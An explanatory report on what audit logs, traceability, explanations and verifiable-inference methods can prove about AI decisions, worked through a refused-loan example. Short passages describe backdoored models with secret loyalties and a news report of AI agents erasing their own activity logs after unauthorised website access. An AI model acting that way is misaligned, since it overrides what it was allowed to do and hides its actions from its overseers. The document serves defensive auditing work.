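# How far audit trails, traceability and explanations can certify an AI system's decisions

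## What would have to be certified

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people. Those people rarely see the software, and the staff who run it often cannot tell how it reached a result. Regulators and standards bodies have responded by asking for evidence: logs of what the system did, a way to link each result to the data and software behind it, and an account of the reasons. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, asks developers and operators in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that others can analyse the outputs. The EU's AI Act has granted a right to an explanation since August 2026, but Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the logging duties that could support such an explanation do not apply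 until December 2027.

Organisations often offer audit trails, traceability and explanations as reasons to trust an AI system's decision itself. Whether they are good reasons depends on exactly what someone is certifying, and the usual terms leave that unclear.

### Auditable, traceable, explainable

A system has *auditability* if independent people can examine it against stated criteria, even if no one understands how it works. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that people often confuse auditability with transparency or explainability. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without them. The auditor does need material to examine. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the job to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. One missing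 field can make it impossible to determine compliance, however many events the log contains.

*Traceability* is the ability to link an output to the inputs, model version, settings and steps that produced it. It comes in degrees. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a system queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can find the event but can't reconstruct it.

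*Explainability* is the ability to tell people why a system produced an output, though the word's definition isn't settled. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, a distinction that everyday usage doesn't make.

Each of these properties can occur without the other two. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica audited it without the vendor's formula and reported bias against defendants of colour. Similarly, a tester could send a lender's website a thousand pairs of invented applications, identical except for the surname, and count the refusals. This would show whether the surname made a difference, even if the lender kept no logs and its own engineers did not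 understand the model.

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research automatically, was traceable but not explainable. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports that when the system failed, its logs showed what had run but not where the reasoning went wrong, and people spent hours reconstructing the decision path by hand. If its owner had kept the system and its logs private, outsiders could not have audited it either.

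A lender whose software is a ten-line scorecard could have explainability alone. Its clerk could tell every applicant exactly which lines lost them points, even if the lender kept no copy of the applications, did not record which version of the scorecard it used, and let nobody from outside see any of it.

### Trustworthy, and certified as such

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that what makes a system worthy of trust depends on context. For example, a film recommender can be trusted despite errors that would disqualify a diagnostic tool. The paper therefore ties trustworthiness to explicit commitments that a particular system must fulfil. NIST's characteristics of trustworthiness are validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST holds that trustworthiness is only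 as strong as the weakest of these, and that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. So a system can keep excellent logs and offer clear explanations and still not deserve trust. An international standard quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026) also requires the system to meet people's expectations "in a verifiable way", which is the condition that matters most to outsiders.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Conformity assessment*, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The IEC, the equivalent organisation for electrical technology, notes that such a statement carries no legal guarantee by itself. To *certify* is therefore to vouch for a stated claim, under stated assumptions, so that others may rely on it without repeating the check. Certifiers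 can offer more or less assurance depending on how thoroughly they check, but they always need a specific requirement to check against, and "this decision is trustworthy" is too vague to serve as one.

### Language models and agents

Many AI systems that now make decisions rely on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, its *weight*. Large models have billions of weights. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, the *training data*, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. A second stage of training then steers the model towards wanted behaviour, for instance by rewarding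 answers that people prefer. The result is a very large file of numbers, with no line such as "refuse if debts exceed a third of income" that an inspector could look up.

The model's input is a *prompt*, which contains the operator's instructions, the request, and any accompanying documents. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance and is then called *sampling*. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" a probability of 0.3, two identical applications can get different answers, because the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time and picks "refuse" if the number is below 0.7 and "approve" otherwise.

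Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates this text too, one token at a time.

An *agent* is a model plus software that lets it act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query. The software carries out this *tool call* and adds the response to the prompt, and the model continues from there. After a few dozen rounds, the final decision depends on a chain of model outputs, retrieved documents and tool results. It also depends on factors other than the model's weights. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists the source code, the model version, the instructions, the retrieval settings, the tool definitions, the runtime settings and the environment. Most of these can change while the code stays the same, and changing even one sentence of the instructions may lead the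 same model to a different decision.

### A refused loan

A lender might let an AI agent handle personal loan applications. The lender's written policy might be to refuse anyone whose unpaid debts exceed a third of their yearly income.

A woman who earns 30,000 euros a year applies to borrow 8,000. The agent reads her application form, her payslips and three months of bank statements. It then queries a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and sells reports on them. The bureau's report lists one unpaid debt of 12,000 euros. She repaid that debt in full two years ago, but a clerk at the bureau entered the repayment in another person's file. Her bank statements are too recent to show the repayment.

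The agent refuses the application. It writes to her that her existing debts are too high relative to her income. The lender's software logs the documents, the query, the bureau's response, the name of the model version, the decision and the reason given. No employee looks at the case before the letter goes out.

### Five claims in one

Suppose the lender tells her that the decision was trustworthy. That sentence runs together at least five claims:

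1. The record is authentic. The log is the one the software wrote, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The output came from the stated model and inputs. The model version named in the log produced this refusal from these documents and this bureau report.
3. The explanation is faithful. Her debts in relation to her income really were what led the model to refuse.
4. The decision is justified. Correct information and good reasons support it, under the standard that ought to govern it.
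5. The system has not been corrupted. No hidden or unauthorised influence reached the decision through the training data, the weights, the inputs or the people who operate the system.

It is tempting to read the list as a ladder on which each rung holds up the next. It isn't one.

An authentic record can be false from the moment it is written. If the lender's supplier swaps in a cheaper model and the logging software keeps recording the old name, the log will be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates how a record came to exist from how well it is protected against later changes. Outsiders can seldom check whether the recorded model is the one running. Azarang cites a survey of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other people's, none of which published information that would let an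 outsider verify that the model in service was the one in the documentation.

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input, roughly the definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Proving that the right model produced the refusal and wrote the reasons in the letter does not prove that those reasons are faithful. Wang and colleagues observe that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. The method in *TRACER* (2026) makes agents attach evidence to each claim they generate. Its checks can confirm that the cited evidence supports the claim, but they cannot prove that the model relied on it.

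A complete list of an agent's steps also doesn't show which of them mattered. Mahale demonstrates this with a toy agent that takes four steps. Two have no effect on the outcome, one is a retrieval that drives it, and the last is a tool call that copies the retrieved value nine times in ten. One test is to redo a step, rerun everything after it, and measure the average change in the outcome. In the worked example, this test gives an idle step the same score as the decisive retrieval, a drop of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because redoing the idle first step also reruns the retrieval with new random draws. Mahale's remedy is to replay the later steps with the random draws of the original run. Idle steps then correctly score zero, but the retrieval also scores zero on about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. The replay also requires a record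 of those random draws.

A faithful explanation does not show that a decision is justified. If a lender's model turned people down because of the street they lived on, an explanation giving that reason would be faithful, but the decisions would still be unjustified. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Checking that the evidence is genuine does not establish justification either. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested AI assessments of job interviews, using software to check that each supporting quotation appeared in the candidate's answers. The check flagged only six of 648 assessments, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant or insufficient to support the verdict. Azarang, who writes about how companies release AI software, separates traceability from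 justifiability on similar grounds, because only a check of justifiability can return a "no".

Finally, a justified decision in one case does not show that the system as a whole is uncorrupted. Someone may have planted a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the *trigger*. Or the model may have a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed tendency to advance one actor's interests. A lending model loyal to a property developer could treat every ordinary applicant correctly and bend the rules only when the developer's name appeared in the file. Thousands of sound decisions about other applicants would be no evidence against the loyalty. Nor does a bad decision show that a system is corrupt, since a system that nobody has tampered with can still make a bad decision from bad information.

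### Powerful systems

The loan agent is a relatively easy case. Its policy fits in a sentence, a mistake deprives one applicant of a loan, and a loan officer with the right documents could redo the decision in minutes. For certification, a *powerful* system is one that has broad discretion, makes high-stakes decisions, and may reason in ways that reviewers cannot check. An agent that set lending policy for an entire bank, or advised a government on which failing banks to rescue, would be closer to this description.

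Nian and colleagues want auditors to check policies that a machine can apply to a log, such as a requirement that a user give approval before a certain tool runs. People give a system broad discretion where they have no such rule to give it, so a certifier has much less to compare the decision with.

High stakes change what counts as enough testing. They give an attacker reason to spend heavily on corrupting the system, and the attacker needs it to fail only once, in a case the attacker chooses. A tester who samples ordinary cases will probably never see that case. A low average error rate may be good enough for a system that decides personal loans, but it is little evidence that a system deciding bank rescues will be right in the one case somebody had a motive to manipulate.

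Reasoning that reviewers cannot follow is probably the worst of these difficulties. *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes a form of opacity in which no person or group can know which functions, variables and data were relevant to a given output. This hardly matters for the loan, because the officer can ignore the model's workings, call the old creditor and redo the division. Reviewers who could not have reached the conclusion on their own cannot check it this way. They have to judge the decision from its record, its stated reasons and the results of a search for tampering, and the decision could be wrong even if all of these were in order.

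## Audit logs and what they prove

Anyone who investigates the refused loan afterwards has to start from the lender's log. Cryptography can show with near certainty that nobody has changed a log since a certain moment, but it can't show that the log was complete or true at that moment. Most problems with audit logs come from this limitation.

### What an entry should hold

An agent's final answer is rarely enough to reconstruct what it did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that agents fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions, so the system it describes logs each action separately, in eight fields. Four fields cover the action itself: what the model proposed, what ran, what changed as a result, and which policy checks the request passed or failed. The other four record any human approval, the sources the agent had read, the exact versions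 of the code, and who delegated the task. The proposed and executed actions need separate fields because the software between the model and the tool can block or alter a request.

A log should also show what authorized the agent to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish permission for a particular request. The lender's agent may hold a password that opens the credit bureau's file on anyone in the country. To show that the query about this applicant was proper, the log has to link it to her application.

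An entry for the whole loan decision might look like this, although a recorder that logs each action separately would produce several linked entries.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 482,113; 9 March, 14:07:31 |
| Authority | Applicant's online request for 8,000 euros; agent acting for the personal loans department |
| Model and settings | Name and version of the model; text of the instructions; sampling settings and random draws |
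| Inputs | Application form, payslips, three months of bank statements |
| Tool call | Query to the credit bureau, with the name and date of birth sent |
| Tool result | Bureau's full response: one unpaid debt, 12,000 euros |
| Policy | Version in force: refuse if unpaid debts exceed a third of yearly income |
| Reasoning text | "Debt 12,000, income 30,000, ratio 40%. Above the limit." |
| Human approval | None required, none given |
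| Decision and effect | Refused; letter sent at 14:07:52, with its full text |

An entry includes the random draws so that someone could later try to replay the decision. Including the reasoning text is more contentious. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under a contract that forbids customers to log it. But a reviewer could learn from the text that the agent had misread a payslip, which the other fields might not reveal. The text may not faithfully report what drove the model, so an entry should label it as something the model wrote, not as the reason for the decision.

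Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched their test logs for policy checks, a structured query returned only relevant entries, while a plain text search returned about 76 irrelevant entries for each relevant one.

### Making the log tamper-evident

An administrator with the right password could change 12,000 to 21,000 in an ordinary log file. Some formats store a checksum, a short number computed from the content, but anyone who edits the content can also recompute the checksum, so it reliably detects only accidental changes. A *tamper-evident log* is designed to let others detect a later change or deletion, even if they can't prevent it. Engineers build one in several layers.

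The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a *hash*. The common choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The loan decision, entry 482,113, includes the hash of entry 482,112, and entry 482,114 includes the hash of the loan decision. If someone edits the loan decision, its hash no longer matches the one stored in 482,114. The forger can correct 482,114, but that changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be corrected. A computer can redo a million hashes in seconds, so the chain reveals the forgery only if somebody other than the forger has kept a later hash to compare.

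Hashing also requires a fixed format for the data. If one program writes 0.4 and another writes 0.40, the hashes differ and a genuine record looks forged. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a format that allows only one way to write each number and one order for the fields.

A chain is slow to check. In a log of one million entries, tying the loan decision to the last hash would mean working through 517,887 later entries, or about 265 megabytes at the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. A *Merkle tree* removes most of this work by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software computes their hashes, h1 to h8. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 to get h34, h5 and h6 to get h56, and h7 and h8 to get h78. Next, it combines h12 with h34, and h56 with h78. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get a single value,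 the *root*, which depends on every entry.

Suppose the loan decision is the sixth of the eight. To give the applicant an *inclusion proof*, which shows that the root covers her entry, the lender sends her the entry and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. She hashes the entry to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the log. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which belong to other applicants.

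Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of one million needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype log for automatic policy decisions and measured about 4 microseconds to check each proof at 100,000 entries. Building and signing the tree for all 100,000 took 97 milliseconds.

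The lender then signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the lender can't later deny having issued that root. Along with the root, Beshane's software signs the number of entries, the period they cover and the hash of the previous signed statement. The number of entries distinguishes logs that have the same root. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the software pairs the last one with a copy of itself, so a log of three entries has the same root as a log of four in which the last entry appears twice. The auditor must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log, since a forger who replaced the whole log could sign it with a new key and store that key beside the signature.

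None of this stops the lender itself from rewriting the log, because it has the key and can sign a new version at any time. The log also needs a *witness*, someone outside the lender's control who keeps a copy of each signed root. If the lender rewrites an old entry, the new root will not match the copy. The witness can also demand a *consistency proof*, another short list of hashes, which shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records websites' security certificates, has long worked this way.

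A witness needs only the root and learns nothing about the applicants. An auditor needs the content of the decisions under investigation, but not the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues put hashes and a few plain details in the sealed log and store the content elsewhere, encrypting each entry under its own key. An auditor investigating three decisions in a thousand receives three keys. The encryption helps only if the hash in the log does not reveal the content, and Beshane warns that hashing does not keep guessable data secret. If a field holds only a debt in whole euros, anyone can hash every number up to a million and see which one matches.

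The last layer, *forward-secure* keys, limits how far back an intruder who copied the lender's key can falsify the history. The software begins with a secret key, and an outside party holds a copy. The software uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, hashes the key to make the second key, and erases the first. It does the same after every entry. An intruder who breaks in at entry 600,000 finds only that entry's key. Hashing it gives the later keys, but the intruder can't reverse the hash to recover the key for entry 482,113, and so can't produce a valid code for an altered version of that loan decision. The outside party can recompute every key from the first and check all the codes. The method doesn't stop a lender who secretly kept the first key from altering entries and computing valid codes for them.

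The idea goes back to work on secure audit logs that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999. It has a limit, which Bindschaedler and colleagues accept for their own system. Once an intruder fully controls the machine, entries from before the break-in are still safe, but nothing guarantees that new ones are true. Within that limit, their recorder caught every edit, deletion and reordering in tests on synthetic workloads, and raised no false alarms. These results follow from the mathematics if theDESIGN is implemented correctly, so the tests are mainly evidence that the programmers made no mistakes. The recorder added about 48 microseconds per entry.

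### Missing and false entries

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the entries it receives, but some events may never reach it.

If someone removes a numbered entry from the log, the gap in the numbering shows that an entry is missing, and Beshane's prototype will not open a log with such a gap. But an event that was never numbered leaves no gap. If a programmer gave the loan agent a second, unrecorded connection to the credit bureau, the agent could query the bureau repeatedly and the log would still pass every check above.

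The lender can reduce this risk by making the agent go through the recording software to reach any outside system. If only the recording software has the bureau's password, the agent can't send the bureau a query without leaving an entry. A bureau that keeps its own list of queries could also reveal one that is missing from the lender's log. Beshane's prototype also returns a signed receipt for each decision. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry and its inclusion proof, so an applicant could at least find out if her case was missing from the log.

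AI agents have sometimes tried to erase or modify their own activity logs, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), so the log must be stored where the agent cannot access it. Investigators who examined the agents' unauthorised access to Australian government websites that year could not determine whether the agents had deliberately concealed their activity.

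Entries can also be false from the start. Beshane's prototype, for example, preserves exactly the model name, user identity and time that another program passes to it, but does not check whether they are true. A sealed entry containing a model's name therefore proves only that some program supplied that name. Human approvals have the same weakness, because any program with access could have written "approved by J. Novak" in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action with a personal key, so that faking an approval would require that key.

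The loan entry contains a different sort of error. "One unpaid debt, 12,000 euros" accurately records the bureau's response, but the woman owes nothing. Labelling the field "applicant's debts" instead of "bureau's response" would have made the entry false, but neither label would have revealed the clerk's mistake. The log is still useful to her because it shows that the refusal rested on one line from one bureau. She now knows which record to dispute, and she needs only a letter from her old creditor to do so.

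### Between the decision and the disk

When a program saves data, the operating system usually keeps it in memory for a short time before writing it to permanent storage. If the power fails in between, the data is lost. So if the lender's software sends the refusal at once and logs it in the background, a crash can leave the applicant with a letter that the log has no record of. The software can prevent this only by waiting until the entry is in permanent storage before releasing the decision, which takes time.

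Beshane had earlier published a design that logged in the background, but reports that its released prototype did not reproduce the claimed performance. Beshane rebuilt the 2026 version around the waiting problem. It checks each request against a fixed rule, without using a language model, then writes a log entry and returns the signed receipt. The receipt records whether the entry had reached permanent storage. Beshane measured the overhead on one Apple M4 Pro computer, using four parallel workers and 2,048-byte requests, and took the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests each.

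| What the software does before it answers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the rule, writes no entry | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Writes a signed entry to memory only | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits until storage has the entry's data | 16.02 ms | 240 |
| Waits until storage has the data and the file's metadata | 16.01 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage made the median request about 113 times slower than writing to memory. Entries have to join the log one at a time to keep their order, so adding workers increased the delay without raising the rate. With one, four and eight workers, the rate stayed near 243 requests a second, while the median delay rose from about 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

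This is a small burden for the lender. Even 240 decisions a second is more than 20 million a day, and an applicant will not notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A service that handles tens of thousands of requests a second would have a reason to write only to memory, but it should then state on its receipts that the entry might not survive a crash. The figures come from one machine and one simple rule, so they could be quite different on other hardware.

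A receipt for permanent storage is reliable only if the disk really stored what it reported as stored. The receipt also doesn't protect against someone restoring the whole log to an older, valid copy, though a witness with a newer root would detect that. The order of logging matters if the software crashes while an agent is doing something irreversible, such as sending money. If the software logs the intention first and the result afterwards, a crash between the two leaves an entry with an unknown outcome. If it sends the money before logging anything, a crash can leave the payment unrecorded.

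### Two versions of one log

A dishonest lender could keep two logs from the beginning. The version for the regulator records that a loan officer reviewed the woman's case and approved the refusal. The version for her lawyer mentions no officer, because the lender does not want to name one who could be questioned. Both versions have unbroken chains, correct inclusion proofs and genuine signatures, so the regulator and the lawyer could each check everything they received and find nothing wrong.

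People shown different versions of the log would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same stretch of the log, both signed by the lender, prove that the lender signed two versions of it. Beshane's prototype has no outside witness, so Beshane claims only that an auditor can verify the version they have seen.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the comparison automatic by publishing each root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that no single party can rewrite. Everyone therefore reads the same root. If the lender publishes a second root for the same batch of entries, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. In their tests, the full system detected every attempt to present conflicting roots. Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 cost $2.30, less than a quarter of a cent per root.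 Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer recent entries exposed, because an intruder can tamper with entries until their root is published.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a commercial timestamping service or an agreed public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides settle on it in advance. The blockchain is for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. Even then, they need to know which blockchain account belongs to the lender, or the lender could publish a different history under each of two accounts. Publishing a root also doesn't oblige the lender to hand over the log entries. If the lender claims to have lost them, the applicant has only a 32-byte root, which shows that a log existed but can't be used to read it. Someone other than the lender therefore has to hold a copy of the entries, under an agreement about who may see them.

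### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a loan agent, the *provider*, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, chooses the fields. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or witnesses, so a log that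 can be edited without detection could still comply.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. For other deployers, six months can be short. A rejected job applicant who first suspects an error after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The duty also covers only the logs under each party's control, and an agent often runs on a model that another company hosts, so the full record may be split between them.

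These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of the three articles but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including the loan agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety law. The European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some of those products, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

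Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two relevant standards, neither of them final in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its final draft. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage, open to comments from national standards bodies. It matters more for compliance if the EU adopts it as a *harmonised* standard, because the law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers. Its entry in the European standards catalogue (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*) gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers of loan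 agents about six months to build to it.

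## Tracing an output to the model that produced it

Sealing a log entry does not prove that the model recorded in it ran. In the 2017 law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed a way for an organisation to prove which rule it had used. They wanted people to be able to check that the organisation had applied one fixed rule to everyone, even if it had good reasons to keep the rule secret. They called this property *procedural regularity*.

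Under their method, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its rule before it sees any applications. The commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes the rule without revealing it. With each decision, the lender publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed rule gives this result for this applicant's data and reveals nothing else. A lender that later switched to a more lenient rule for its directors' relatives could not produce valid proofs for them, although it could have written that exception into the rule from the start. The method also guards against *fairwashing*, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes as using a biased model on customers and substituting an unbiased one during an audit.

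Tracing an output is much harder for a language model than for an ordinary program. The model's "rule" is its weights, and a model with 32 billion weights performs more than a hundred trillion multiplications to read 4,096 tokens.

### The claim as an equation

*Verifiable inference* covers methods that let an outsider check that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes this claim as y = F(W, x, r).

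| Symbol | Meaning | In the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| y | The output | "Refuse", and the reasons the model wrote |
| W | The weights, fixed by a published commitment | The model version that the lender names |
| x | The whole prompt | The lender's instructions, the applicant's documents and the bureau's response |
| r | The *seed*, a number from which the software derives all its random draws | A value that the lender did not choose |
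| F | The procedure that turns the other three into y | The arithmetic, the rounding and the sampling rule |

An agent calls its model several times, so a full decision needs several of these equations. In the first, y is the query to the credit bureau, and in a later one, x includes the bureau's response.

A lender that controls the random seed can often get the answer it wants without altering the model. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and the lender would like to approve a friend. If it tries ten seeds, there is a 97% chance that at least one gives "approve", and every step of that run will be genuine. In Sable, Solberg's system, the person checking therefore supplies a random number, and the software hashes it together with the prompt, the sampling settings and the commitment to the weights to get the seed. The lender can still fake server outages until it receives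 a number that produces the answer it wants, so Solberg suggests counting the outages.

The checker also has to see all of x. If the lender could hide the first few lines of the prompt, those lines might contain an instruction to refuse. The commitment to W has to come from somewhere other than the server being checked, such as a public registry, because otherwise the server could commit to any model.

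### Running the model again

Running the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed often gives a different answer, even when nobody has cheated, so this obvious test can fail for the model that did produce the output.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

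Large models mostly run on GPUs, chips that split a long sum into parts and work on them at the same time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. Different orders give slightly different results. If two tokens are almost tied, that slight difference determines which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

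Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model can give different outputs for the same input even when the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random. In one of its experiments, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical runs of the model Qwen-3-235B with this setting gave 80 different outputs.

So if an auditor replays the loan decision and gets different text, that alone is poor evidence that the lender swapped the model. Engineers can write software that always adds numbers in the same order, which makes runs on one type of chip identical. This would help a lender and an auditor who agreed to use the same hardware and software, but providers use many kinds of both. The auditor also needs the model's weights to replay the decision, and a company that sells access to a closed model will be reluctant to share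 them.

### Measuring the mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest runs differ and measure by how much. Their score, Token-DiFR ("divergence from reference"), relies on how most current software picks a token.

For each possible token i, the model computes a raw score ℓᵢ, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The software draws a random number gᵢ for each token from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies this number by the *temperature* T, a setting that controls how much chance matters, and adds the result to the logit:

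zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The sampler picks the token with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, it picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gives that token at that temperature. The seed determines every noise value gᵢ, so two computers that follow the procedure with the same seed add the same noise and can pick different tokens only because of rounding in the logits.

To check a text, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model. This is quicker than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. At each position the verifier adds the noise and finds its own winner, t̂. If the provider's token was t\*, the score for that position is the difference between the two totals:

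δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T · g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T · g[t\*])

When the tokens agree, δ is zero. Suppose T is 1, and the logits are 0.85 for "refuse" and 0 for "approve", which give probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. The seed gives noise of 0.09 and 0.67, so the totals are 0.94 and 0.67 and the verifier's result is "refuse". If the provider's text has "approve" instead, δ is 0.27. If rounding on an honest provider's machines moves the totals by no more than a few hundredths, it can't produce a gap that large.

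One token rarely provides enough evidence, so the verifier caps extreme scores and averages over many positions. It then compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

A provider's most tempting shortcut is probably *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 4-bit weights needs about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit version and is cheaper to run, but it is a slightly different model. Token-DiFR identified 4-bit quantisation within 300 output tokens, about the length of a refusal letter. When one batch of that size came from the advertised model and another from its 4-bit version, the 4-bit batch had the higher score more than 99.9% of the time.

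Smaller changes are harder to find, especially if the verifier has to allow for several types of chip. With one model, unaltered runs on two different GPUs varied so much that a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect.

The bigger weakness, for the loan, is that an average detects repeated deviations much better than a single one. A lender could run the right model and then change one word in one file, from "approve" to "refuse". That might leave one high score among 300, or perhaps none if the totals for the two words were close. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give rare large deviations more weight, which should help if the change produces a high score but not if the totals were close.

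Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a compact fingerprint of these values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which a verifier with the model's weights can recompute. Ong and colleagues report that it caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold did not reliably detect reduced precision (quantisation). Their own fingerprint needs only two tokens to do so.

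They also point out that a provider can get around all such fingerprints by writing any text it likes, running it through the genuine model, and sending the fingerprints that result. If a clerk at the lender typed the refusal by hand and the lender did this, the fingerprints would match perfectly. A match therefore shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

### A signature from the chip

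Some processors and GPUs can run a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. On request, the hardware uses a private key tied to the chip to sign this hash together with a fresh random number from the person asking. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. The chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a real chip of that type.

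On its own, this signature identifies only the software that started, not the weights or the answer. To connect the signature to the refused loan, the attested program would have to hash the weight file as it loads it, stop if the hash does not match the published commitment, and sign each prompt and answer with a key that the attestation also covers. Someone independent would have to read the program to confirm that it does all this, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does.

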